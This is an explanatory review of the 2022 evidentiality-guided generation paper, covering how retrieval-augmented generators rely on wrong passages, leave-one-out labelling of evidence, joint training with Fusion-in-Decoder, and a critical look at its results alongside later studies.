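# Evidentiality-guided generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks (Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, 2022)

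## Why answer generators rely on the wrong passages

Language models that answer questions from retrieved text often receive the right passage but answer from a different one. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, NAACL 2022) addresses this problem by training the model to also predict which passages contain real evidence.

A language model holds many facts in its weights, but incompletely. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements them with text fetched for each input. The retriever takes an input $x$, such as a question, searches a large collection like Wikipedia, and returns the $N$ passages it scores as most relevant, $P = \mathcal{R}(x)$. The generator, a language model, reads the input and those passages and writes the output, $y = \mathcal{G}(x, P)$. Researchers usually trained the retriever first, then trained a generator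 on the passages the finished retriever returned. The generator therefore learned from a mixture of useful and useless passages, without labels to distinguish them.

Asai and colleagues started from Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a generator that Izacard and Grave published in 2021, and used it as both their base model and their main baseline. FiD builds on T5, a model with an encoder, which turns text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. It puts the question in front of each passage and encodes each of the $N$ pairs on its own, so that passage $i$ becomes a matrix $\mathbf{p}_i$ with one vector per token. It then joins the $N$ matrices end to end into one long representation $\tilde{\mathbf{P}}$, and the decoder attends to all of it while writing:

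$$P(y \mid x, \tilde{\mathbf{P}}) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x, \tilde{\mathbf{P}})$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$th token of an output $T$ tokens long. Because the passages are encoded separately, the encoder's computation is proportional to the number of passages, and only the decoder can compare one passage with another. The original FiD used 100 passages per question; to save computation, Asai and colleagues used 20, with the base size of T5.

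Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi tested their method on three kinds of task. In open-domain question answering, the question comes without a passage. Natural Questions Open contains queries that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. The metric for both is exact match (EM), the share of generated answers that match an accepted answer. In fact verification, the model labels a claim as supported or refuted, and the metric is accuracy. The two datasets are FEVER and FaVIQ-Ambig, whose claims were built from an existing collection of information-seeking questions. In the dialogue task, Wizard of Wikipedia, the model writes the next turn of a conversation, and an F1 score measures how much its words overlap with the human reply.

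| Dataset | Metric | Training examples | Top-20 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions Open | EM | 79,168 | 82.1% |
| TriviaQA | EM | 78,785 | 75.2% |
| FEVER | accuracy | 104,966 | 98.1% |
| FaVIQ-Ambig | accuracy | 17,008 | 100.0% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | F1 | 63,734 | 96.2% |

Top-20 recall is the share of development examples for which at least one of the 20 retrieved passages contains the answer string or, for FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia, comes from the right Wikipedia article. On Natural Questions, top-20 recall was 82.1%, but FiD gave an accepted answer to only 46.9% of questions. Generator errors explain only part of this gap, because exact match marks some right answers wrong and a passage can contain the answer string without helping to answer the question.

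A retrieved passage can contain the correct answer without supporting it. One question in Natural Questions is who is in charge of enforcing the Pendleton Act of 1883, which made merit the basis for US federal jobs. The accepted answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. The third passage the retriever returned contains that exact phrase, but only because the act's author, Dorman Eaton, later became the commission's first chairman. A generator that copies the phrase gets full marks even though nobody could learn from the passage who enforces the act.

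Evidentiality is whether a passage contains correct evidence for the output. Asai and colleagues call a passage positive if it does and negative if it doesn't, even if it contains the answer word for word. Searching for the answer string is therefore an unreliable test of evidence, and it can't be used for fact verification, where the output is only a verdict and there is no answer string to find.

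### What FiD got wrong

To find out why FiD failed, Asai and colleagues manually examined 50 of its errors on the Natural Questions development set. They attributed 23 to the dataset, because annotators had missed another correct form of the answer or the question was too ambiguous to have just one. Among the others, they report, the retriever had often found the right evidence but FiD had failed to answer from it. They give no count for this, although the rest of the paper depends on the claim and at most 27 genuine errors support it.

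In the paper's examples, the passage FiD attended to most shares many words with the question but is about the wrong thing. For a question about the most recent execution in the United States, that passage was about Billy Bailey, the last person hanged in the country. For a question about when the second season of *Hyori's Bed and Breakfast* aired, it was about the second season of a different show, *Queen Sugar*.

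In a second analysis, Asai and colleagues checked whether FiD's answers appeared in the retrieved passages. They found 99.5% of its correct answers in at least one passage, compared with less than 95% of its wrong answers. For the top ten passages, the figures were 96% and 79%. They read the first difference as a sign that the model falls back on answers memorised in training when the passages lack evidence. They cite Longpre and colleagues (2021), who found that question-answering models often repeat memorised answers if the passages they saw during training were unreliable.

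Memorisation can't explain most of the errors, though. Close to 95% of the wrong answers matched text in some passage, which suggests that the model usually took its answer from the wrong place, although a memorised answer may also happen to occur in a passage. Subtracting the reported figures shows that roughly 16% of wrong answers appeared only in passages below the top ten, against 3.5% of right ones, a difference the paper does not discuss. Asai and colleagues describe FiD as relying on passages that the retriever ranked high, whether or not they contain evidence. These counts don't really show that, because the wrong answers came from the top ten less often than the right ones. The counts would look much the same if the retriever had put nothing useful near the top for many of those questions, so the evidence that the generator is at fault comes from the hand-read errors.

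There is in any case a good reason to expect a generator to behave this way, and it lies in the training objective. FiD learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{gen} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, x, \tilde{\mathbf{P}})$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the $j$th token of the accepted answer. The loss falls whenever the model makes the accepted answer more probable. The passages enter only as something to condition on, and no term depends on which of them supplied the answer. Suppose the Pendleton question turns up in training. If the decoder copies "United States Civil Service Commission" out of the sentence about Eaton, the loss drops exactly as far as it would if the decoder had used a passage on enforcement, and the update strengthens whatever cue led it to that sentence.

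The model can also lower its training loss by memorising answers. If the training questions resemble the development questions, about 18% of them, or some 14,000, have no passage containing the answer string among the top 20, and the model has hardly any other way to improve on those. When the output is one of two labels, a guess is also right about half the time.

The training signal still has some value. Over many thousands of examples, real evidence should predict the accepted answer better than shared words do, and FiD clearly learned something from that. But the signal is indirect, and training doesn't correct the model for using a spurious cue when that cue happens to lead to the accepted answer.

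### Distraction in current models

T5-base is tiny by current standards, and there has been more research on retrieval since. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of how irrelevant text interferes inside small open models, reports that Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that retrieved text fills factual gaps that a model's own memory cannot. Yoran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on a mix of relevant and deliberately irrelevant passages to make them more robust.

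In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) made the recent measurement closest to the 2022 setting, using text passages and Natural Questions. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to answer from that passage or abstain. They scored each passage by the probability that the model failed to abstain, and counted passages above 0.8 as hard. They then placed a hard passage beside the gold one, which human annotators had marked as containing the answer, and averaged accuracy over both orders. All seven open models tested, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, lost about 6 to 11 points of accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Passages that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy less, by between half a point and about five points.

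These passages were chosen because they mislead, so an average irrelevant passage would cause a smaller drop. But retrievers also tend to select misleading passages. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranks highest are the most distracting to the generator, and that those at the top are even more distracting after a reranker, a second model, reorders the results.

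How well correct evidence protects a model from a misleading passage depends heavily on the kind of error in the passage. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters statements that were true but concerned the wrong entity, time or place, much like the Billy Bailey passage. On questions the models otherwise answered correctly, such a statement alone switched them to the wrong answer it supported in 29.3% of cases, but in only 0.9% when a gold statement was beside it. False statements about the right subject still misled the models in 21.0% of cases with the gold statement present. This may be why the hard passages of Amiraz and colleagues do damage even next to the evidence, since a language model wrote many of them under instructions to put forward a wrong answer, hedged or negated. The *MisleadQA* contexts are also single explicit claims,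 which are easier to tell apart than long passages.

Irrelevant passages now hurt the strongest models only slightly, at least when the evidence is also retrieved. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions about long documents, which the models read as page images. They compared answers from the gold pages alone with answers from the top three pages a retriever returned. On the 886 non-chart questions where those three pages included every gold page, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points. When retrieval missed a gold page, they lost 35 to 39 points. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points even with every gold page present. In 87% of such errors by the two Gemini 2.5 models tested, the model cited the correct page but extracted the wrong value from it. This is a milder form of FiD's failure,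 since the model at least found the right page.

Current systems often run their own searches, and they can leave evidence unused at an earlier step, when they choose which results to open. Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Question's Gambit*, ran a search agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 830 hard questions and traced its 79 wrong answers, a modern counterpart to the 50 errors of FiD. The search had failed to find a document with the answer in only 3 cases. In 53, it had found one that the agent never opened or cited. Skipping the right document in a list of snippets differs somewhat from FiD's failure, because FiD had all the passages in its input. In the remaining 23 cases, the agent had opened or cited a document with the answer and still answered wrongly.

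In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of the argument about the training objective. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning and then tested it with distractors that a language model had written to resemble the question. With a reward for the final answer alone, its score fell from 29.0 to 28.0 on MultihopRAG and from 33.1 to 31.8 on SealQA, but rose from 17.5 to 22.4 on MuSiQue. When they added a reward for picking out the helpful information while reasoning, the three scores were 32.0, 36.7 and 20.5. This support is modest, since adding the reward gave higher scores than the answer-only reward on two of the three question-answering sets and a lower score on the third. The added reward also requires knowing which text is helpful, and most datasets record only questions and answers.

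## How passages are labelled as evidence without new annotation

To train a generator to recognise evidence, Asai and colleagues needed a label for each retrieved passage in the training data. Natural Questions supplies some of these labels, because its annotators marked a paragraph, called the long answer, that answers each question. But they marked it only in certain Wikipedia articles, and the retriever may find equally good evidence elsewhere. Treating the marked paragraph as the only positive would mislabel that other evidence as negative.

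The usual substitute for annotation is to label as positive every passage that contains the answer string. Asai and colleagues checked this on 20 training questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the answer. In 30% of the cases, the passages with the answer string gave no evidence for it, as with the sentence about Dorman Eaton. With only 20 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The rate is probably higher further down the ranking, since the top three are the passages the retriever scored as most relevant. Short answers make the problem worse because they can appear in all sorts of text, as with "seven" in one of the paper's examples. The method also doesn't work for dialogue or fact verification, which have no answer string to look for.

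### Two earlier methods

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, had already tried to label evidence by watching how a model reacts when text comes and goes. They worked on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and wanted to stop models from guessing the answer from half of those facts. Their procedure starts from the sentence that contains the answer and adds one sentence at a time, up to five. At each step it scores every candidate sentence $S$:

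$$\Delta P_S = \big[P(A \mid Q, S \cup E) - P(A \mid Q, E)\big] + \big[P(A \mid Q, D) - P(A \mid Q, D \setminus (S \cup E))\big]$$

Here $P$ is the model's confidence in the correct answer $A$ to question $Q$, $E$ is the set of sentences chosen so far, and $D$ is the whole text. The first bracket measures how much adding candidate sentence $S$ to the set raises confidence, and the second measures how much removing both $S$ and the set from the text lowers it. The procedure adds the highest-scoring sentence to the set and stops early if the score turns negative.

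On the training set, this method recovered 87% of the sentences that human annotators had marked. Of the sentences it chose, 61% were ones the annotators had marked, compared with 37% if every sentence had been chosen, so the scores helped. The method depends on knowing HotpotQA's two relevant paragraphs in advance and on finding the answer string in one of them.

String matching remained common in open-domain question answering. In *R2-D2*, Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues (2021) trained a reranker with one positive passage per question. They used the human-marked passage if there was one, and otherwise the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. Their figures for Natural Questions imply that about 12,400 of the 71,238 questions used for the reranker depended on the string match. All the negatives came from passages without the answer string, so the reranker was not trained on any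 negatives like the Eaton sentence. For a second component, which extracts answers from passages, they treated every match as correct but acknowledged that some might come from the wrong context.

### Leave-one-out generation

Asai and colleagues wanted a method that needs only inputs and correct outputs. They first trained an ordinary FiD model on the target dataset. For each training example, they ran this model once per passage, leaving out a different passage each time, and checked each output against the correct one. A passage is positive if the model fails without it but succeeds in every other run. It is negative if the model succeeds without it but fails in every other run, which suggests that the passage was misleading the model.

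In an invented example, the question asks when the Larkfield Bridge opened, and the accepted answer is 1931. Of the ten retrieved passages, passage 4 gives the bridge's opening date, passage 2 says the Larkfield Tunnel opened in 1938, and the other eight are useless. FiD answers the question ten times, each time with a different passage left out. It answers 1938 without passage 4 and 1931 in the other nine runs, so passage 4 is labelled positive and the other nine passages get no label.

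Now suppose that passage 9 also gives the bridge's opening date. When passage 4 is missing, FiD can find the date in passage 9, and when passage 9 is missing, it can find it in passage 4. It answers correctly in all ten runs, so neither passage gets a label, although both hold the evidence. Other situations can also leave evidence unlabelled:

| Situation | Runs with the right answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
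| Only passage 4 holds the evidence | All except the run without 4 | 4 is positive |
| Passages 4 and 9 both hold it | All ten | None |
| Passages 4 and 9 each hold half of it | All except the runs without 4 or without 9 | None |
| FiD has memorised the answer | All ten | None |
| Passage 4 holds it, but passage 2 misleads FiD | Only the run without 2 | 2 is negative |

A set of ten passages can yield at most one label, and only 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers yield a label. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses evidence when several passages hold it or when the model has memorised the answer. This does limited harm because the method leaves unlabelled passages out of the mined data instead of counting them as negatives. They report that enough good examples remained to adapt a classifier to a new task, but do not say how many.

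A deeper weakness is that a passage can influence the answer without being evidence for it, and the test detects only influence. Suppose the retriever misses passage 4 but returns one mentioning that the bridge's designer died in 1931. If FiD copies the year from that passage, removing the passage makes FiD fail, so the test labels it positive. Asai and colleagues wanted their generator not to rely on passages like this.

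For question answering, Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi split the top 20 passages into two groups of ten and ran the test within each group, so two passages with the same evidence can both be labelled as evidence if they fall into different groups.

Fact verification needed a different version because it has only two possible verdicts. FiD tends to give each one several times over ten runs, so there is rarely just one run that differs from the rest. Asai and colleagues therefore split the top ten passages into two groups of five. A passage is positive if every run that includes it gives the right verdict and the run without it gives the wrong one. They also added a rule that all five passages are negative if every run gives the wrong verdict.

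This produces more labels but probably less reliable ones. If each verdict were an independent coin flip, one verdict would differ from all the others by chance in 2% of groups of ten and 31% of groups of five. Real verdicts are not independent, since the runs share most of their passages, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect. The rule for unanimous errors is also risky, because FiD can give a wrong answer even when its passages include good evidence. Still, the method can find evidence where there is no answer string to match. For the claim that John Glenn was a military test pilot, it selected a passage about his first flight test assignment.

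Dialogue allows many acceptable replies, so Asai and colleagues used the F1 overlap with the human reply, again in groups of five. They labelled a passage positive if the average F1 of the runs with it was more than 0.1 higher than the F1 of the run without it, and negative if the average was more than 0.1 lower.

Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi found that this rule produces more false positives than the other two. In one conversation, a speaker asks when the first skateboard was invented, and the human reply is that it started in the early 1900s. The rule labelled as positive a passage about electric skateboards that mentions a petrol-powered board from 1975. Such a passage can help the model write a loosely related reply that shares more words with the human one, which raises F1 even though the passage supplies no evidence.

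The procedure also takes a lot of compute. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, labelling Natural Questions takes 20 runs for each of 79,168 training questions, or about 1.6 million runs with nine passages each. Because FiD encodes passages separately, an implementation could encode each passage once and repeat only the decoding.

### The labelling model

Leave-one-out generation labels too few passages to cover a training set, so Asai and colleagues used its output to help train a labelling model. This model is a classifier built on RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. It takes the input $x$, one passage $p_i$ and the correct output $\hat{y}$, and estimates the probability that the passage is evidence, $p(e_i \mid x, p_i, \hat{y})$.

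The method needs no new annotation, but most of the labelling models' training data came from existing human annotation in one dataset, Natural Questions. Asai and colleagues took the dataset's long answers as positives and, for each question, sampled two other passages from the same article as negatives. This gave about 250,000 examples, of which they held back a tenth for development. They then added the leave-one-out examples for each task and trained a separate labelling model for each. Removing the leave-one-out examples lowered the final scores by only 0.2 to 0.4 points in the paper's ablation.

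Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi then ran the labelling model over all the passages in the training data and used its predictions as silver labels in place of the missing gold ones. The released data include these labels for the top 20 passages of each training query, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the code's documentation, *Evidentiality-guided Generator*.

The labelling model has a much easier task than the generator because it is given the correct output and only has to judge whether a passage supports it. It judges each passage separately, so duplicates are no longer a problem, and both passages with the bridge's opening date can be labelled positive. In the paper's examples, it labels passages from several articles as positive for the same question, and for another question it rejects every passage that contains the answer string. Evidence split between two passages remains difficult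 to label because neither passage is sufficient alone.

To check the silver labels, Asai and colleagues sampled 50 development questions from Natural Questions. For each question, they took up to two passages labelled positive and two labelled negative, all containing the answer string. They judged that 95% of the positives gave sufficient evidence and 96% of the negatives did not. The sample is a hard test for the labelling model because string matching would have labelled all of these passages positive.

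The result is good, but the check behind it was limited. The authors did the judging themselves, and they do not report hiding the model's labels while they read. They also checked only Natural Questions, the source of the 250,000 training examples. The labelling models for fact verification and dialogue had to apply what they learned from Natural Questions to claims and conversations, with help from the noisier mined examples. The paper has no comparable accuracy figure for these models.

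### Leave-one-out tests since 2022

Researchers now often use leave-one-out tests for context attribution, which means tracing an output back to the parts of the input that caused it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score a source $s_i$ by how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the model's own response $R$ to query $Q$ in context $C$:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

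This method needs no correct answer, and it gives a graded score instead of the pattern of successes and failures that Asai and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to older research on which input features and training examples influence a model. Calculating exact scores requires running the model once for each source and once for the full context. Liu and colleagues made the calculation more than 300 times faster by using shortcuts, such as scoring the response with a smaller model from the same family.

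A graded score can show a small drop that the 2022 test would miss, but redundant evidence still hides a passage's effect. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this on claims whose origin they could establish by replacing a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it had answered from memory. Across six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, leave-one-out scores separated remembered claims from claims based on the passages only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their explanation is that a model can often produce the same value from the remaining passages or from memory, so removing one passage causes only a small drop whichever source it used. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without any context worked better,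 with an average AUROC of 0.79, though Abbas and colleagues still consider that too inaccurate to act on.

Long documents often repeat facts, as when a report shows a figure in a chart and again in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions that each had answered correctly and whose input repeated the needed fact. When they masked only the location marked in the benchmark, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they masked every known copy, 20% to 53% did. In 41% to 56% of cases, masking only the marked location would therefore have failed to show that the answer depended on the document. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model.

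Masking all copies of a fact together partly solves this problem. Yuan and colleagues masked the copies that software found automatically, which closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated location. Masking all the copies can show that an answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) instead divides credit among sources using Shapley values, because leave-one-out scores give redundant sources too little credit. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. If either of two identical passages is enough for the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of sources, which means more than a million subsets for 20 passages. Patel and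 colleagues avoid this by having a language model score how well each source supports each point of the answer and computing the shares from those scores. Like the 2022 labelling model, this method handles duplicates by judging each source's support separately, and it does not determine which source the generator used.

*ECoRAG*, by Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), builds on the idea of evidentiality, citing Lee and colleagues (2021) and Asai and colleagues, to shorten retrieved documents by keeping the sentences that serve as evidence. Jeong and colleagues object that the earlier tests do not show whether a large model answered from the document or from memory. They count a sentence as strong evidence if the model cannot answer without any text but can answer with that sentence. Any other sentence is a distractor if it stops the model from using strong evidence, and weak evidence if it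 does not.

Measuring a sentence's effect by adding it to an empty input, instead of removing it from a set of sentences, prevents a duplicate from hiding that effect. But the labels then depend on what the model has already learned. If it can answer a question without any input sentences, even a sentence that states the answer counts as weak evidence at best.

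## Training the generator to answer and judge evidence together

Silver labels for every training passage allowed Asai and colleagues to penalize the model for mistaking useless passages for evidence, which FiD's training objective did not do. Their model keeps FiD's encoder and answer decoder and adds a second T5 decoder, the evidentiality predictor. The answer decoder attends to all the encoded passages together, while the predictor processes one passage's matrix $\mathbf{p}_i$ at a time and generates that passage's label, "positive" or "negative", as text.

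Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{gen} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{class}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{gen} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, x, \tilde{\mathbf{P}}) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{class} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(e_i^{silver} \mid x, \mathbf{p}_i)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ is FiD's own loss. $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ grows when the predictor gives a low probability to a passage's silver label $e_i^{silver}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Asai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for question answering and dialogue and 0.1 for fact verification. They don't explain the difference, but the sizes of the two terms may be the reason. Guessing between two verdicts adds about 0.69 to $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$, while guessing the labels of 20 passages adds 20 times as much to $\mathcal{L}_{class}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ would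 have dominated early training for fact verification.

The answer decoder learns only from $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$, but the encoder learns from both terms. The labels can therefore affect the answers only by changing how the encoder represents each passage. For example, if the labelling model has marked the passage about Dorman Eaton negative, the joint loss stays high until the encoding also reflects that the passage is not evidence of who enforces the Pendleton Act. The answer decoder can then use that information when it distributes its attention.

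Unlike the labelling model, the predictor is not given the correct output, because both decoders share an encoder and the answer decoder could copy it. Without the answer, the encoder has to learn to identify from the question what kind of text would settle it, which the answer decoder also needs. Asai and colleagues present this as an intuition, writing that the task is "hopefully teaching" the encoder to relate passages to questions. The loss does not force the answer decoder to use what the encoder has learned.

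When the trained model answers a question, the answer decoder attends to all 20 passages, including any that the evidentiality predictor would label negative. Going by the paper's description, deleting the predictor after training would not change any answers. Asai and colleagues suggest that the predicted labels could help practitioners understand the model's behaviour, but they do not report how accurate those labels are.

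### Results against FiD

The joint model scored higher than FiD of the same size on all five datasets.

| Dataset | Split | FiD | Joint model | Gain | Extra correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | test | 48.3 | 49.8 | 1.5 | about 54 of 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | test | 67.2 | 67.8 | 0.6 | about 68 of 11,313 |
| FaVIQ-Ambig | test | 64.3 | 65.7 | 1.4 | about 66 of 4,688 |
| FEVER | development | 89.5 | 89.8 | 0.3 | about 31 of 10,444 |
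| Wizard of Wikipedia | development | 16.9 | 17.9 | 1.0 | not applicable (F1) |

The two development-set results are slightly less reliable because Asai and colleagues used the development sets both to choose which saved version of each model to keep and to tune $\lambda$, a setting that FiD doesn't have.

In the published abstract, Asai and colleagues claim a new state of the art on FaVIQ-Ambig, FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia. On FaVIQ-Ambig, the joint model beat the best earlier system, but plain FiD did not. That earlier system, built on the larger BART-large, scored 64.9% on the test set. On the other two datasets, plain FiD already beat the best published development scores they list, with 89.5 against 88.1 on FEVER and 16.9 against 15.5 on Wizard of Wikipedia. On the public leaderboards, which also include unpublished systems, the joint model ranked second on FEVER with 88.5% and fourth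 on Wizard of Wikipedia with an F1 of 17.3.

Asai and colleagues do not claim a record for question answering. R2-D2, a system by Fajcik and colleagues, had reached 55.0 on Natural Questions and 69.9 on TriviaQA with 1.29 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the joint model. Asai and colleagues argue that their training method could be combined with better retrieval, but they did not test this.

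### Which parts of the method helped

Asai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on three development sets.

| Version | Natural Questions (EM) | FaVIQ-Ambig (accuracy) | Wizard of Wikipedia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.9 | 69.6 | 17.9 |
| Without leave-one-out data | 47.6 | 69.2 | 17.7 |
| Simpler labels instead of mined ones | 47.3 | 69.1 | 18.0 |
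| Without joint training (plain FiD) | 46.9 | 67.8 | 16.9 |

Joint training produces most of the gain even when the labelling model is trained only on Natural Questions annotations. This setup gives 0.7 of the full method's 1.0-point gain on Natural Questions, 1.4 of 1.8 on FaVIQ-Ambig and 0.8 of 1.0 on Wizard of Wikipedia, and leave-one-out generation adds the rest.

The simpler labels differ by dataset. For Natural Questions they come from matching the answer string, a noisy method that still improves the score by 0.4 points. For FaVIQ-Ambig they rely on the answers to the questions behind the claims, and for Wizard of Wikipedia they mark every passage from the correct article as positive. The full method doesn't use this extra information. Asai and colleagues write that replacing the mined labels lowers performance on all three datasets, but on Wizard of Wikipedia the score in their table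 rises from 17.9 to 18.0. That difference is probably noise, and the result is still good for the mined labels, because they match labels that depend on information most datasets lack.

The paper lacks two useful experiments. The first would train the labelling model on leave-one-out data alone, to show whether the method works without the human annotation in Natural Questions. The second would repeat the joint training with randomly shuffled labels. A second task can improve a model simply by making the training answers harder to memorise, and the ablations don't separate that effect from the benefit of learning about evidence.

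### Whether the model attends to better passages

To check whether the joint model used better evidence, Asai and colleagues compared it with FiD on the 4,260 development claims of FaVIQ-Ambig. The two models gave different verdicts on 793 claims. The joint model was right on 54% of these (about 428) and FiD was right on the rest (about 365), a net gain of roughly 63 claims for the joint model.

They then set aside the disagreements in which both models gave their highest attention to similar passages, and inspected the remaining 192 claims by hand. The passage with the highest attention was more relevant for the joint model in 43% of these claims and for FiD in 14%. Both models' passages were irrelevant in 29% and equally relevant in 14%. One false claim named Roger Danuarta as the actress who played a dance-show judge in the film *Munna Michael*. The joint model attended most to the film's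 cast list, which gives that role to Chitrangada Singh, and labelled the claim false. FiD attended most to a passage about the American series *Dancing with the Stars* and labelled the claim true.

A three-to-one ratio is unlikely to be due to chance, although Asai and her colleagues did the judging themselves and do not mention hiding which model had favoured which passage. The bigger limitation is that the ratio covers few of the disagreements. In about 600 of the 793, the models favoured similar passages and still reached opposite verdicts, so a better choice of top passage can't explain most of the changed answers.

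Attention to relevant passages is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) trained T5-base FiD models on sets of ten passages in which one, two or three were relevant, then tested them on sets with three relevant passages out of ten. In the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers, models trained with one relevant passage gave the relevant passages 56.3% of their attention, compared with 47.4% for models trained with three. But the more selective models answered fewer questions correctly, 88.6% compared with 93.0%. Akimoto and colleagues suggest that a very selective model overlooks some relevant passages. When they imposed the same split of attention between relevant and irrelevant passages on all the models, the gap in accuracy shrank, so attention does affect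 the answers.

Asai and colleagues also hypothesise that their method shifts attention towards passages the retriever ranked lower, but the evidence is weak. The passage that received the most attention ranked below the top ten in 45.8% of examples for the joint model and 44.8% for FiD. Picking at random from 20 passages would give 50%, so by this measure FiD already barely favoured the higher-ranked passages.

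Zhang, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Passage-Mask*, hid passages from a trained FiD model that scored 50.1 on Natural Questions. Hiding the first passage lowered the score to 44.5, and hiding the top five lowered it to 35.7, while hiding only the fifth lowered it by half a point. They conclude that FiD overfits to the top-ranked passages. But those passages are also the most likely to contain the evidence, so a model that judged evidence perfectly would also lose accuracy without them.

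### The hard questions

Asai and colleagues also conclude that their method helps most on harder examples. They gave both models only the top-ranked passage and called an example easy if both answered correctly, and hard otherwise. They then gave the models all the passages and compared them on each group.

| | FaVIQ-Ambig, easy | FaVIQ-Ambig, hard | TriviaQA, easy | TriviaQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
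| Examples, as printed | 1,700 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 8,800 |
| FiD | 74.5 | 62.9 | 94.8 | 37.1 |
| Joint model | 75.6 | 64.6 | 94.8 | 36.0 |

The TriviaQA figures contradict the conclusion, because FiD is ahead on the hard questions. The figures appear in the version that Asai and colleagues posted on 14 May 2022, two months before the conference proceedings. The group sizes can't be right either, since they add up to 12,800 but the development set has only 8,837 questions.

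The two scores for hard questions are most likely in the wrong rows. The joint model beat FiD by 67.7 to 67.1 on the whole TriviaQA development set, so if the models tied on the easy questions, the joint model must have been ahead on the hard ones. With the two scores swapped, both models' results imply that about 53% of the questions were easy. As printed, FiD's scores imply 52% and the joint model's 54%, a larger difference than rounding can produce. The swap would restore the paper's conclusion for TriviaQA, with a gain of 1.1 points on hard questions and none on easy ones.

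The pattern is much weaker on FaVIQ-Ambig. The gain was 1.7 points on hard claims and 1.1 on easy ones, a difference well within sampling error for groups of this size. The division into hard and easy claims is also doubtful on this dataset. With only the top passage, FiD was right on 53.4% of claims and the joint model on 54.7%, barely better than chance, so both models probably guessed on many of the "easy" claims.

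### How much of the gain could be noise

Asai and colleagues write in the abstract that their model "significantly outperforms" FiD on all five datasets. They report no significance tests or repeated training runs, so readers have to estimate the noise in the results themselves.

One source of noise is the choice of test questions. If two equally good models differ in correctness on $m$ questions, each should be right on about half of them, and the gap between their scores will typically be around $\sqrt{m}$ questions. On FaVIQ-Ambig the models differed on 793 examples, so a typical gap would be about 28. The actual gap was 63, and chance would produce one at least that large about 3 times in 100. The paper doesn't say how many examples the models differed on in the other datasets. The 54 extra correct answers on Natural Questions would pass the usual 5% threshold if the models differed on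 fewer than about 760 of the 3,610 questions, which is plausible. The 31 extra correct verdicts on FEVER would pass only if the models differed on fewer than about 250 of the 10,444 claims.

Training is a second source of variation in scores, because the same model trained with different random seeds gets different results. Akimoto and colleagues trained each T5-base FiD model with three seeds, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. When the test passages had the same mix of relevant and irrelevant text as the training passages, the standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.7 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 to 3.4 on TriviaQA. Akimoto and colleagues used smaller training sets and far fewer training steps than Asai and colleagues, whose models may therefore have varied less.

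By this standard, the Natural Questions gain of 1.5 points is probably real, though one run per model isn't enough to be sure. The gains on TriviaQA and FEVER could be noise if taken alone, and so could the 0.2 to 0.4 points from leave-one-out data. But all five gains are positive, which counts in the method's favour. If joint training made no difference, that would happen about once in 32 tries.

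### Comparisons by other researchers

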